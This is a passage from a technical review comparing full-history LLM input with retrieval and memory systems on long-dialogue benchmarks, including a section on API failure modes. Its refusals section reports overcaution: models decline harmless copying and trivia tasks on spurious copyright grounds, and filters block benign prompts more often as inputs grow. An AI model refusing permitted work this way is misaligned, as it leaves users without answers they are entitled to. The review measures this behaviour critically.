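accuracy ≈ r·Aₛ + (1 − r)·a0.

With r = 0.90, Aₛ = 0.85 and a0 = 0.125, the result is 0.78. Retrieval is then more accurate than the standalone model only if the standalone model scores below 0.78 on the full dialogue. More generally, if the standalone model scores A(N), retrieval wins when

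r > (A(N) − a0) / (Aₛ − a0).

If the standalone model scores 0.60, a recall of 0.66 is enough. If it scores 0.80, retrieval needs a recall of more than 0.93.

The formula doesn't depend directly on dialogue length, so accuracy stays flat as long as the search keeps finding the same share of the evidence. With a recall of 0.25, accuracy would be 0.31 and could stay just as flat.

The formula treats partly retrieved evidence as missing, although A-MEM's results in *BioMem* suggest that some of it can be useful. Aₛ also has to be measured on inputs from a real search. Accuracy on the evidence alone would be too high, because a search also returns look-alikes.

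### Testing the trade

Ghaffari and colleagues express the same trade as an extension of their theorem on attention. They call the selection step a gate. It passes at most K distractors to the model and loses the evidence with probability η. In the notation used for the theorem, they give the bound

accuracy ≤ η + a0 + (1 − a0)·Φ(t)^K.

The benefit of the gate is that the bound depends on K instead of N. The paper describes η as a penalty, but here it raises the bound, because the formula allows for the model answering correctly every time the gate loses the evidence. With a0 = 0.125, t = 4, K = 16 and η = 0.21, the bound is 1.21, which is above the maximum possible accuracy of 1 and so doesn't limit it.

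Their own assumptions support a stricter version. If the gate has dropped the evidence, the evidence receives no attention, so accuracy in those cases is at most a0. This gives

accuracy ≤ (1 − η)·[a0 + (1 − a0)·Φ(t)^K] + η·a0,

which is the trade formula with r = 1 − η and the theorem's bound in place of Aₛ. For the same numbers it gives 0.82. Without a gate, the original theorem gave 0.16 for 100,000 distractors.

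They tested the gate with GPT-4.1 on 100 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two supporting paragraphs. They added other paragraphs to produce inputs of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. The model answered each question twice, once from the full input and once from only the 16 paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, kept in their original order. For the three longest inputs, they also tried selecting more paragraphs, using separate questions to choose a number that would let BM25 find both supporting paragraphs at least 90% of the time.

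| Input length | Paragraphs (median) | Both found in top 16 | Accuracy, full input | Accuracy, top 16 | Accuracy, larger selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 29 | 94% | 66% | 64% | |
| 32K | 232 | 92% | 65% | 65% | |
| 128K | 930 | 86% | 59% | 64% | 62% (top 64) |
| 256K | 1,857 | 82% | 59% | 58% | 64% (top 128) |
| 512K | 3,711 | 79% | 57% | 59% | 64% (top 192) |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the full input did no measurable harm and the gate brought no measurable gain. At 512,000 tokens, the gate's effect depended on whether the search had found both paragraphs. It had found both for 79 questions, and the model answered 56 of these correctly from the selection and 47 from the full input. On the other 21 questions, the model answered 3 correctly from the selection and 10 from the full input, which left the gate with a net gain of two correct answers.

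The larger selections lost less evidence, which shifted this balance. With 192 paragraphs, the gate's advantage at 512,000 tokens grew to 7 points, though with only 100 questions the 95% confidence interval is 0 to 14. The model's input also grew from roughly 2,200 tokens to 25,000. The selections of 64, 128 and 192 paragraphs were 7%, 7% and 5% of the total, so the number of passages needed to maintain recall grew nearly in proportion to the full input. A fixed k keeps the model's input short, but here recall fell as the full input grew. A better search might have needed fewer passages, since BM25 also did much worse than embeddings in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

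### Evidence in several places

Recall falls quickly when a question needs several pieces of evidence. If a search finds each session with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all four sessions a question needs only 66% of the time. With the earlier values for Aₛ and a0, accuracy is then 0.60 instead of 0.78.

Real searches can do worse than this because some of the evidence may not resemble the question, like the sentence about the hallway in BABILong. In one test by Garg and colleagues, a memory system received three facts separately: Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question was what Carlos ends up doing on the kind of afternoon he adores. The system retrieved the first fact and an unrelated one about someone wearing bright scarves on foggy mornings. A second search using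 the words of the first fact could have found the second.

People may also use the same word for different things. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats, where "token" can mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. On questions about such terms, accuracy was 14% with BM25, 22% with an embedding search and 38% with the strongest memory system. Across all six types of question, however, BM25 scored 43%, close behind that memory system's 46%. These scores are low partly because the benchmark kept only questions that a retrieval-based system had failed to answer.

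Implicit evidence combines these difficulties. Suppose a user never says they are vegan, but once asks what to use instead of eggs in a cake, and months later asks whether a pair of boots contains leather. If the user then asks for a restaurant, neither earlier question looks much like that request. The connection becomes clear only when someone puts the two questions together and infers a preference, which a similarity search doesn't do.

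A memory system could make this inference in advance and store "user is probably vegan", but it would have to recognise two stray remarks as signs of the same habit. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of implicit cues in conversations with images and sound, lists failure to recognise such links as a separate type of error. The system stores each occurrence but never connects them, so the model reasons from one isolated event. Retrieving more of the stored entries would help only if the answering model then made the connection itself.

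### Look-alikes that get through

Even perfect recall doesn't guarantee a good answer. Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) wrote 1,717 tasks for *UTILMEM* that ask for a plan or summary based on several earlier sessions. The median task drew on three to six evidence sessions, depending on the subject area, compared with two in LongMemEval. They surrounded these sessions with look-alikes that shared their vocabulary but had a different purpose. For example, one user wants a plan for when they freeze during therapy, and a look-alike session is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet.

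In one experiment, the model received all the evidence sessions and added distractor sessions in shuffled order, which is what a search with perfect recall but poor precision would return. Two grading models compared each answer with a reference answer based on the evidence alone. A score of 100 means the answer was as good as the reference.

| Model | 10 unrelated sessions | 10 look-alike sessions | 40 look-alike sessions |
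|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

Most of the drop in score from look-alikes came from the first ten sessions, and about two were enough to lower the score by a quarter. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Wikipedia passages. This makes k harder to choose, because a larger k retrieves more of the evidence, but any look-alikes retrieved with it can cancel the benefit.

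Ten unrelated sessions also lowered the scores by about 30 points, far more than unrelated filler did in the secret-code tests. Some of this loss is plausible, because writing a plan from five sessions is harder than copying a number. But the scoring probably exaggerates it, because the starting score of 100 comes from a light paraphrase of the reference answer. A newly written answer could lose points just for including different details. The gap between unrelated and look-alike sessions is more reliable because both conditions required new answers, although the two kinds of session may have differed in length.

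A complete RAG pipeline showed a similar limit on the same tasks. When the search found at least 80% of the evidence sessions, average scores in the five subject areas ranged from 6.4 to 7.9 out of 10. Finding more evidence improved the answers in every area.

The memory systems scored lower than plain RAG over the original conversation turns. RAG averaged about 59 out of 100 with each of three embedding models, while A-MEM scored 56.0, EverMemOS 48.4, MemOS 47.5, LangMem 40.7 and Mem0 17.3. In one of Mem0's failures, a user wanted a plan for the household's cash, including money tied up in a car overpayment and insurance for visiting parents. Mem0 returned entries about holding 30% to 40% of "game cash" in reserve, from a conversation about a board game like Monopoly. The model replied that it could not make a real financial plan from these memories.

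Mem0's score is so low that its configuration may be partly responsible. Qing and colleagues found that Mem0 had returned entries in the two failures they checked, but they did not examine the whole setup. The benchmark also favours systems that keep the original text, because it includes only tasks whose answers got worse when the researchers removed sessions. A system that condenses conversations into short facts would probably do better on questions about single facts.

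### Errors in writing the memory

When a memory system gives a wrong answer, the error could come from any of its stages. Garg and colleagues designed tasks to distinguish these sources of error. They gave four memory systems short texts, then had a grading model check whether each needed fact was in the store, whether its important details had survived, and whether the search had returned it.

In one text, a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored summary included his automaton building and his motivation chart but omitted the threshold. Without it, the model replied "Probably not a full new build" when asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10. The correct answer was a plain no.

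To check the grading model, the researchers labelled 364 such memories by hand. Of these, 214 had failed at some stage: the search had missed 106, the system had never stored 56, and 52 had lost an important detail. This was a sample for checking the grader, so the proportions are only a rough guide to how common each error is. They also vary widely by task:

- When a rule's condition was spread over several sentences, the systems mostly lost it in summarising.
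- When the model had to combine several preferences, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes, most systems had stored them but failed to retrieve them all.
- When the text was a long description of a person, Mem0 often left details out of the store, because its language model issued too few commands to save them.

Common remedies did little. Retrieving 20 entries instead of 5 helped mainly with the combined preferences, and giving the memory system a stronger language model brought no general improvement. Storing each text word for word rules out summarising errors, but this approach did poorly when the answer needed several facts, perhaps because nothing in the store linked them.

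Later updates can damage a memory that was correct at first. *MemTrace* (2026), an analysis of errors in memory systems, found that some of Mem0's updates kept an entry's topic but overwrote its details. For example, "the user bought a blue bicycle from a neighbour in May" could become "the user owns a bicycle". Storing summaries at several levels can also cause details to be missed. *DynamicMem* (2026) attributes some failures of a system called MemoryOS to searches that return an overview when the question needs a particular record.

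Retrieval errors were the most common kind on more conventional questions. *EvalMem* (2026) traced the wrong answers of seven memory systems, most running on GPT-4o-mini, to writing, retrieval or answering. The table gives the share of all questions with each kind of error. One wrong answer can count in more than one column.

| Question set | Writing | Retrieval | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 7.7% | 22.1% | 6.5% |
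| LongMemEval | 8.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 9.7% | 25.9% | 5.0% |

The "retrieval" category here also includes cases where the search found the evidence but ranked it too low or returned it among too much other text. The results also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched each store. Their first method missed 29.8% of the LoCoMo evidence that was there, which would have made many retrieval errors look like writing errors. Searching with the text of the evidence as well as the question reduced this to 4.4%.

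These results don't necessarily conflict with condensed memories' poor performance on the planning tasks. Many LoCoMo questions are about a single fact, which a short entry can preserve, but a plan may depend on dozens of details that the entry leaves out.

The same researchers then tried to make the stored facts easier to find by adding an index to each system's store. The index had pages for recurring people and topics, as well as entries phrased like likely questions, all pointing back to the original records. This raised average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on LoCoMo and 2.3 on LongMemEval, which is a small gain given that about a fifth of the questions had retrieval errors.

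## When no answer comes back

A system whose search misses the evidence usually still gives an answer, even if it's wrong. Sometimes, however, a system returns nothing usable. A benchmark may record all such cases as "no response" and score them zero, even though their causes are very different. In some cases the model never received the dialogue, so the added text can't have distracted it.

Programs usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts the dialogue and returns the reply with some technical data. These data include a status code (200 for success, 400 for an invalid request), the reason the model stopped writing, and counts of the tokens it read and wrote. Together they are enough to identify most of the events in this table.

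| What happened | What the program receives | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection for overflow | Error 400 and no reply | Counting tokens before sending |
| Silent cutting of the input | A normal reply, with an input count below the number of tokens sent | Turning off automatic cutting |
| Answer cut off | Part of a reply, with a stop reason that names a limit | Leaving room for the answer |
| Empty output | No visible text, often with a high count of reasoning tokens | A larger output budget |
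| Refusal | A stop reason such as "refusal", or an apology in ordinary text | Another model or another wording |
| Abstention | A normal reply stating that the answer cannot be found | A shorter input that contains the evidence |
| Unreadable format | A normal reply that the scoring program cannot interpret | An enforced format or a more flexible grader |

### Inputs that do not fit

The provider's software rejects an oversized input before the model computes anything. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the API then returns error 400 with the message "prompt is too long" for every Claude model. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes the same default for OpenAI's models. Even a small excess leaves the user without an answer. In the forum post *Unexpected 200k Token Limit Error (Ultra Tier)* (2026), a user's log shows a failed input of 201,206 tokens, 0.6%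 over the limit of 200,000.

According to Anthropic, the context window has to hold the dialogue, standing instructions, tool definitions, tool results, and the answer itself, including any reasoning before it. Systems with retrieval can therefore overflow it too. In another forum post, *Responses API*, a developer often received the error code "context_length_exceeded" even though users typed only short messages. The app searched files and automatically loaded earlier turns, and the developer suspected that one of these had filled the window.

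The input limit can also be well below the advertised window. A forum answer in *How do the models handle input sizes over the context window length?* gives the GPT-5 series a window of 400,000 tokens but an input limit of 272,000. It adds that developers on cheaper account tiers can get a similar error from a cap on tokens per minute, which is unrelated to the model. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, so the dialogues in PrefEval and LongMemEval would fit easily. An average HorizonBench history of 163,000 tokens would overflow a window of 128,000.

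Silent cutting is harder to notice than an error. The "truncation" setting in OpenAI's API defaults to "disabled", which produces the error, while "auto" drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. In PrefEval the user states the preference in the first turn, so it would be dropped first. The model would then recommend a seafood restaurant in a fluent, complete reply, and the experimenter might conclude that the turns about the boiler had distracted it.

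In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that "auto" cut any input above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, even though the models involved had far larger windows. If that happened to the longest PrefEval dialogues, the model would never see roughly the first 90 of the 300 turns. This is one developer's observation, but anyone can check for the problem by comparing the API's input token count with their own. If a program uses prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper, Anthropic's API splits the input count across three fields, and the total the model received is their sum.

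Chat apps manage the conversation history themselves. According to an Anthropic help page, the company's app can drop the oldest messages first, and for some paying users it summarises earlier messages as a conversation nears its length limit. When it summarises, the app acts as a memory system, so a test typed into it may not measure a standalone model. Anthropic's API offers similar summarising as an option.

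### Replies that run out of room

An input can fit in the context window and still leave too little space for the answer. Suppose the window is 200,000 tokens, the input is 195,000, and the program allows up to 8,000 tokens of output. For Claude models older than version 4.5, the API rejects this request by default. For version 4.5 and later, the API accepts it, and the model can write up to 5,000 tokens before it stops with the reason "model_context_window_exceeded". If the answer needed only two lines, the newer model would return all of it, while the older model would never receive the request. On a benchmark, the newer model would look more robust to added text, although the only difference would be in how the API checks requests.

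Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate reason, "max_tokens", for replies that reach the program's own output limit. OpenAI's API reports "max_output_tokens" in both situations, so only the token counts show which limit applied. According to Anthropic, when a request leaves too little room for the reply, its coding agent Claude Code automatically retries with a smaller output limit and, if that cannot work, condenses the conversation.

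OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that a model that reasons before answering can reach either limit before it writes any visible text. The developer then pays for the reasoning and receives a blank reply. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, but this may be too little for hard problems. On the olympiad problems used by Rodionov and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b averaged 24,180 reasoning tokens, so many of the problems probably took more than 25,000.

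A tight limit on output length could also make distraction look worse than it is. *Lost in the Noise* found that models reasoned longer when the added text resembled the question. With a tight limit, more of their replies would be cut off before reaching an answer, including some that would have been correct.

The forum answer about input limits also describes tests with cut-off replies, in which OpenAI's Responses interface returned whatever visible text a GPT-5 model had written, while the older Chat Completions interface returned nothing. Two benchmarks that use different interfaces could therefore record the same event differently.

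A program can also cause a blank reply by the way it arranges its messages. Anthropic describes empty replies of two or three tokens that carry "end_turn", the normal stop reason for a finished answer. They typically follow a tool result, and one common cause is that the program adds its own text directly after that result. The history then shows user text after every tool result, so Claude follows that pattern and ends its turn. Resending the request unchanged does not help, but sending the tool result on its own usually prevents the problem. A memory system that runs its searches as tool calls could lose answers this way even with perfect recall.

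### Refusals

In a refusal, the model or a safety filter declines the task. Anthropic's filters return the stop reason "refusal" with HTTP status 200, so a program that checks only for errors would miss it. Another field gives the policy category, and Anthropic suggests retrying on another Claude model. OpenAI's API can mark a reply as incomplete because of a "content_filter". A model may also refuse in ordinary words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which a program can detect only by reading the text.

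Refusals are rare on harmless questions. Chroma counted 69 refusals in the 194,480 calls of its needle tests, or 0.035%, far too few to explain the drop in accuracy on long inputs. Refusals were more common when Chroma asked models to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word inserted. Claude Opus 4 did not attempt 2.89% of these tasks, and GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%.

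GPT-4.1's refusals typically began around 2,500 words. About 400 of the 1,090 texts for each pair of words were at least that long, so its refusal rate on those was probably close to 7%. Chroma left unattempted tasks out of the scores, which makes the results for the longest texts look somewhat better than they were. It dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter had blocked 60.29% of the model's outputs.

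In one strange refusal, Opus 4 declined to copy a text consisting of "San Francisco" 24 times and one "sf", on the grounds that the request might be testing whether it would reproduce copyrighted material. Copying is an unusual task because the output has to be as long as the input, so these rates probably don't carry over to short questions about a dialogue. However, Du and colleagues measured recitation only in open models because commercial models occasionally refused to recite evidence from long inputs, though they don't report how many times this happened.

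Refusals were a larger problem for some models in 2024. Leng, Havens and colleagues at the software company Databricks tested 20 models in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). They increased the input from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding retrieved passages, and had GPT-4o classify several models' failures on Natural Questions. For these questions, the search had found every needed document by 8,000 tokens, so longer inputs added mostly distractor text.

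When asked who played Mrs Warboys in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, Claude 3 Sonnet replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material such as song lyrics. An earlier blog post on the same work, Databricks' *LLMのロングコンテキストRAGパフォーマンス*, reports copyright failure rates of 3.7% at 16,000 tokens, 21% at 32,000 and 49.5% at 64,000. The post does not specify whether these are shares of all answers or of the failures. The questions were the same at every length, so the added passages must have triggered the refusals. Leng and colleagues suspect that the training behind this behavior did not include long inputs. Unlike an overflow error, such a refusal is a real effect of added text on the model, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could find the answer.

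Google's API blocked more of the same Wikipedia-based prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro as they grew longer, in one case citing a medium probability of sexually explicit content. A longer input gives a filter more chances of a false alarm, but the subject also matters, since blocks were very rare on questions about Databricks' own products. Leng and colleagues left blocked prompts out of the accuracy figures, so Gemini's score of more than 0.85 on Natural Questions at two million tokens covers only the prompts that passed the filter. If the filter had blocked a fifth of all prompts, the model would have answered about 68% of all questions correctly.

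### Abstentions

Leng and colleagues' "refusal" category also includes replies stating that the passages do not contain the answer. These abstentions should be counted separately because the model did attempt the task. They return status 200 and a normal stop reason, as other finished answers do, so a program cannot use those fields to tell them apart.

Abstaining is the right response when the search has missed the evidence, but an error when the evidence is in the input. In one of Chroma's examples from LongMemEval, the question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did, and the answer was six days. Chroma had removed the questions that had no answer, so every abstention in this test was a mistake. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 abstained so often on the full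 histories that they scored below older Claude models.

The same caution helped in Chroma's needle tests with look-alike distractors. Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers, and GPT models gave the most, often confidently. Plain accuracy does not reflect this difference because it scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero.

The choice between two such models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 25, while another gets 75 right and 25 wrong. If each wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, their scores are 70 − 5c and 75 − 25c, so the first model is better when c exceeds 0.25. For the vegan user in Lisbon, a wrong answer could spoil an evening, while an abstention means sending one more message.

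The surrounding software can also respond to an abstention by searching again with a larger k or passing the model the full dialogue, whereas a confident wrong answer doesn't signal that either is needed. Developers can instruct a model not to invent facts, which reduces made-up answers but can also suppress correct ones that require some inference.

### Answers that a scoring program cannot read

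Some replies contain an answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. For the MMLU exam questions, Du and colleagues told models to give only the number of the right option and ended the prompt with the unfinished sentence "The correct option is". A chat model that began with an explanation could lose the point even if it then chose correctly. This may partly explain why Claude scored below chance on long versions of these questions.

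Other replies contain no answer at all. When Databricks asked its own model, DBRX, for the top scorer of the 2014 World Cup, it described a table of top scorers instead of naming one. Databricks' blog post reports such failures to follow the instruction at 5.2% with 8,000 tokens and 50.4% with 32,000. Asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, Mixtral, another open model, repeated the Chinese character for "dream". In Chroma's copying task, Qwen3-8B wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

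Developers can reduce formatting problems by having the API enforce a structured format, as OpenAI's can, or by using a language model as the grader. But grading models also make mistakes. The one Leng and colleagues used agreed with human graders about 88% of the time.

### Scoring the missing answers

Suppose a standalone model receives 100 questions, each about a different dialogue. Forty of the dialogues are too long for its context window, so it can't answer those questions. It answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, so its accuracy is 0.45 over all 100 questions and 0.75 over the 60 whose dialogues fit.

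The lower figure is the right one for choosing a system for dialogues of these lengths, because a user whose dialogue overflows gets no answer. The higher figure is the right one for studying distraction, but only when compared with the model's accuracy on the evidence alone for the same 60 questions, because the dialogues that fit are shorter and their questions may be easier. If the model scores 0.80 on the evidence alone for those 60, the added text has lowered its accuracy by 5 points. Comparing 0.80 with 0.45 would suggest a loss of 35 points, but 30 of those come from the overflow.

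The 40 zeros are not evidence of distraction, because the model processed none of those dialogues. It would also have scored zero if the added text had been blank lines or extra copies of the evidence. A model with a larger window might answer anywhere from none to all of the 40 questions correctly.

Prompts that a filter blocks before the model reads them belong with the overflows. Abstentions and the model's own refusals belong among the 60, because the model had the dialogue and failed to answer. Silently cut inputs are the most troublesome, since the resulting errors look like ordinary wrong answers. A study of distraction has to use the token counts to find and remove them.

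Both figures also help in choosing between systems. Suppose a memory system answers 60% of the questions correctly, for short and long dialogues alike. It scores higher than the standalone model over all 100 questions (0.60 against 0.45) but lower on the dialogues that fit (0.60 against 0.75). Sending only the 40 overflowing dialogues to the memory system would give 45 + 24 = 69 correct answers, more than either system gets alone.

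## When the full history does as well or better

Using a memory system only for dialogues that are too long for the model's context window makes sense if the model does better alone on the dialogues that fit. Some models do better alone on some questions, occasionally by a wide margin.

### Two ways to shorten the same input

One way to test whether a shorter input helps is to cut text from a long one and ask the question again. The result depends heavily on what is cut. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortened the same samples to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length in two ways. One method dropped the middle. The other located the evidence first and dropped only distractor text. The second method was easy to apply on BABILong, because a pattern-matching rule could find the facts hidden in the books. It then removed some of the book text between those facts.

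The table gives accuracy on 240 BABILong questions. Arjmandi ran the full text once for each method, and the two sets of scores differed by at most 0.012. The table shows the full-text scores from the second method's run.

| Model | Full text | 25% kept, middle cut | 25% kept, only distractor text cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
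| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.308 | 0.950 |

Anyone who saw only the middle-cut scores would conclude that models need long inputs. In fact those scores mostly measure lost evidence. A quarter of the samples contained no book text at all, so a cut could remove nothing but facts, and on the single-fact questions among them Opus fell from 1.00 to 0.40. Over all 240 samples, the complete set of facts survived the cut to 25% in only 0.8% of cases. (That figure somewhat overstates the damage, because a question needs only one to three of the facts.)

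Removing only the distractor text raised Haiku's score by 8 points and Sonnet's by 10, more than chance would easily explain. The gain was probably about a third larger on samples that had any book text to remove. But both models' scores were oddly low before the removal. Haiku's 0.196 was close to the 0.167 expected from guessing among the six rooms where the facts take place, even though half the samples had at most about 2,000 tokens. An answer counted only if its first line matched exactly, so some correct answers in the wrong form may have scored zero.

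Arjmandi says the results for the two larger models were flat because both had already reached their ceiling. This fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus, which still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On questions that need two facts, Opus scored 0.90 without book text, 0.35 with 8,000 tokens of it, and 0.40 with 32,000. Each score covers only 20 questions, but the pattern suggests that the first few thousand tokens cause most of the drop in accuracy, and that 8,000 tokens are about as harmful as 32,000.

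If so, Arjmandi's conclusion about retrieval doesn't follow. He treats the scores at 25% as an upper bound on what perfect retrieval could achieve, and calls the possible gain modest. But perfect retrieval would return almost nothing but the facts, which is close to the condition in which Opus scored 0.90.

The experiment is also narrow. Half of the BABILong inputs were shorter than about 7,000 tokens, none was longer than about 32,000, and the tasks are artificial. A single author did the work. Still, the experiment shows that removing distractor text can help one model and have no effect on another when both answer the same questions.

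### Up to 300 work conversations

In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) compared giving Google's Gemini 2.5 models the full history with using the memory system Mem0, as the history grew from 2 to 300 conversations. The three work at Salesforce, and their simulated users are mostly office workers such as financial analysts and IT administrators. They generated the filler and the evidence conversations by the same process. They argue that the filler in LongMemEval comes from other sources, so a system might recognise the evidence by its style.

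| Question | Full history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact the user stated | 95%, falling to 84% | 78%, falling to 61% |
| Six facts, with 300 conversations | 83% | 25% |
| A suggestion that fits the user's preferences | 77% to 90% | 30% to 45% |
| A suggestion that fits an unmentioned circumstance | 63% to 82% | 25% to 45% |

In an example of the last type, a user breaks an ankle and weeks later asks how to relax at the weekend. Accuracy with the full history fell as conversations accumulated, but it never fell below Mem0's on any of these questions.

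The trade formula for retrieval gives a rough idea of how far behind Mem0 was. If the answering model is right 95% of the time when it has the evidence in a short input, and almost never without it, Mem0's 61% accuracy corresponds to a recall of about 0.64. It would have needed about 0.88 to match the full history. If Mem0 had found each fact independently with probability 0.61, it would have found all six only 5% of the time, so its 25% on those questions is better than that assumption predicts.

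With the full history, the model answered questions that needed six facts almost as accurately as those that needed one. It probably helped that the user had stated the facts outright. On LongMemEval, by contrast, much of the loss came from questions that combine several sessions. Accuracy also varied with model size. With 300 conversations and six facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89%, Flash 83% and Flash Lite 52%.

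Mem0 is a weak baseline, though. It did far worse than plain RAG in the planning tasks by Qing and colleagues, and Pakhomov and colleagues did not report a test of plain RAG. The results from Pakhomov and colleagues show that the full history beats Mem0, but they are weaker evidence that it beats retrieval in general.

According to the paper's subtitle, the first 150 conversations don't need RAG. That number is based mainly on cost and waiting time, since the full history was still more accurate than Mem0 at 300 conversations. With the full history, the time to answer rose from one or two seconds to 23. Mem0 took three to seven seconds throughout, so it was faster after 10 to 20 conversations. The cost per answer rose from 0.1 cents to about 9 cents with the full history, and stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 cents with Mem0. Pakhomov and colleagues report that Mem0 was up to 95 times cheaper.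 That ratio is rough, because elsewhere they give 1.9 cents for Flash and 6.8 cents for Pro at the same length, and 52 cents for Pro on a harder type of question.

The paper suggests using the full history for about the first 30 conversations and accepting its rising cost up to about 150. These thresholds are difficult to convert into tokens because the paper says its histories reach 3 million tokens but current context windows hold a million, so the longest histories would not have fitted into a single call.

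One alternative was more accurate than the full history in one test. A model read the conversations in blocks of ten and extracted whatever was relevant to the question, then a second call answered from the extracts. Unlike a memory system, this method processes the history after the user has asked, so it can select information without predicting what will matter. With 300 conversations and one relevant circumstance, it scored 70.8% against 63.5% for the full history. With two circumstances in different conversations, it scored lower, at 57.7% against 65.5%. A likely reason is that a remark can look irrelevant when the model reads it without the related remark in another block.

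The blocks can run in parallel, which shortens the wait, but a model still has to read every token. Using the cheap Flash Lite for the extraction reduced accuracy only slightly on the questions about one circumstance (63.4%). When Flash Lite read the whole history in one pass, accuracy on questions about preferences was only 28.1%, compared with 77.3% for the full history.

### Dialogues of up to ten million tokens

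Longer dialogues favour added memory more clearly. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark of 100 simulated dialogues of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 20 questions each. Every dialogue follows one user through a continuous story, so much of the added text concerns the same people and plans as the evidence, unlike in PrefEval, where it comes from strangers' chats. A grading model checks each answer against a list of required points, and most scores are the average share of points satisfied.

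The researchers compared the full dialogue with plain RAG, which retrieved the five most similar exchanges, and with their own memory system, LIGHT. After every exchange, LIGHT has a model write notes on important facts, along with index entries that link to the original text. When the notes exceed 30,000 tokens, another model condenses them to 15,000. The model that answers questions gets the retrieved exchanges, the most recent turns, and the parts of the notes that a filter judges relevant.

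RAG had a higher overall average than the full dialogue in nearly every comparison. With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at a million tokens, RAG scored 0.307 and the full dialogue 0.259. But one of the ten question types asks about things the dialogue never mentions, so the right response is to abstain. RAG scored 0.742 on these questions and the full dialogue 0.221. A system that abstained on everything would get full marks on this type, and a model is more likely to abstain when the search returns little of use. Llama's averages over the other nine types are as follows.

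| Dialogue length | Full dialogue | Plain RAG | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100K tokens | 0.245 | 0.270 | 0.331 |
| 500K | 0.293 | 0.279 | 0.329 |
| 1M | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.325 |
| 10M | 0.111 | 0.199 | 0.246 |

Plain RAG and the full dialogue scored about the same up to a million tokens, though the full dialogue scored higher on simple recall of details at all three lengths. LIGHT scored highest throughout, and its score barely changed between 100,000 and a million tokens.

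The fall at 10 million tokens occurs because none of the tested models accepted that much text, so Tavakoli and colleagues gave them only the most recent part that fitted. They say that Llama 4 Scout has a window of 10 million tokens but needed more computing power than they had. In August 2026, *Context as an Environment* still described BEAM's longest dialogues as too long for current models to read directly.

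The crossover depends heavily on the model. Again without the abstention questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B did better with the full dialogue than with RAG at 100,000 tokens (0.278 against 0.226) but worse at 500,000 (0.187 against 0.242). Its window was 128,000 tokens, so it can't have read most of the longer dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano had windows of a million tokens, but with dialogues of that length RAG was well ahead of the full dialogue for both Gemini (0.218 against 0.150) and GPT-4.1-nano (0.249 against 0.157). For these two, distraction or length itself is a more plausible cause than overflow, although the longest dialogues may have slightly exceeded their windows too.

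Removing LIGHT's search made no difference at 100,000 tokens, because the notes were enough. At 10 million tokens, removing either the search or the filter lowered performance by more than 8%. Plain RAG beat LIGHT at that length when both used Gemini, by 0.216 to 0.192.

LIGHT calls a model at least twice for every exchange, even if no one ever asks about it, but then needs only a fraction of the dialogue for each question. Using the full dialogue requires no preparation but takes up to a million tokens per question. LIGHT therefore suits users who return to the same history often.

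All of these scores are low. The best overall average in the comparison was about 0.36, and no method scored above 0.06 on questions that require noticing a contradiction between distant turns.

### Logs in which most entries count

The full history has its clearest advantage when the answer depends on a large part of the input. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI agent trying to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the agent queries a search tool, makes a guess, and gets feedback on which attributes of the guess were right, wrong, too high or too low. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Some questions about the logs concern a single round, others concern how often a value occurred across all rounds, and the hardest require finding the one candidate that fits every clue.

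Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the whole log, or the output of plain RAG or one of three memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0 and MemoryOS). The model did better with the whole log at most lengths. MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the logs grew. RAG's scores were stable but clearly lower. The researchers show these comparisons only in charts. The only cost they give is a total of $15,633 for all calls to commercial models.

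They argue that summaries and selective search break the chain of deduction, because every clue is a necessary premise. This is convincing for the final guess. But they had every system retrieve exactly five passages, which is too few to count something across hundreds of rounds. A program that ran an exact search over the log would answer a counting question easily. The result is therefore stronger evidence about similarity search that retrieves only a few passages than about external memory in general.

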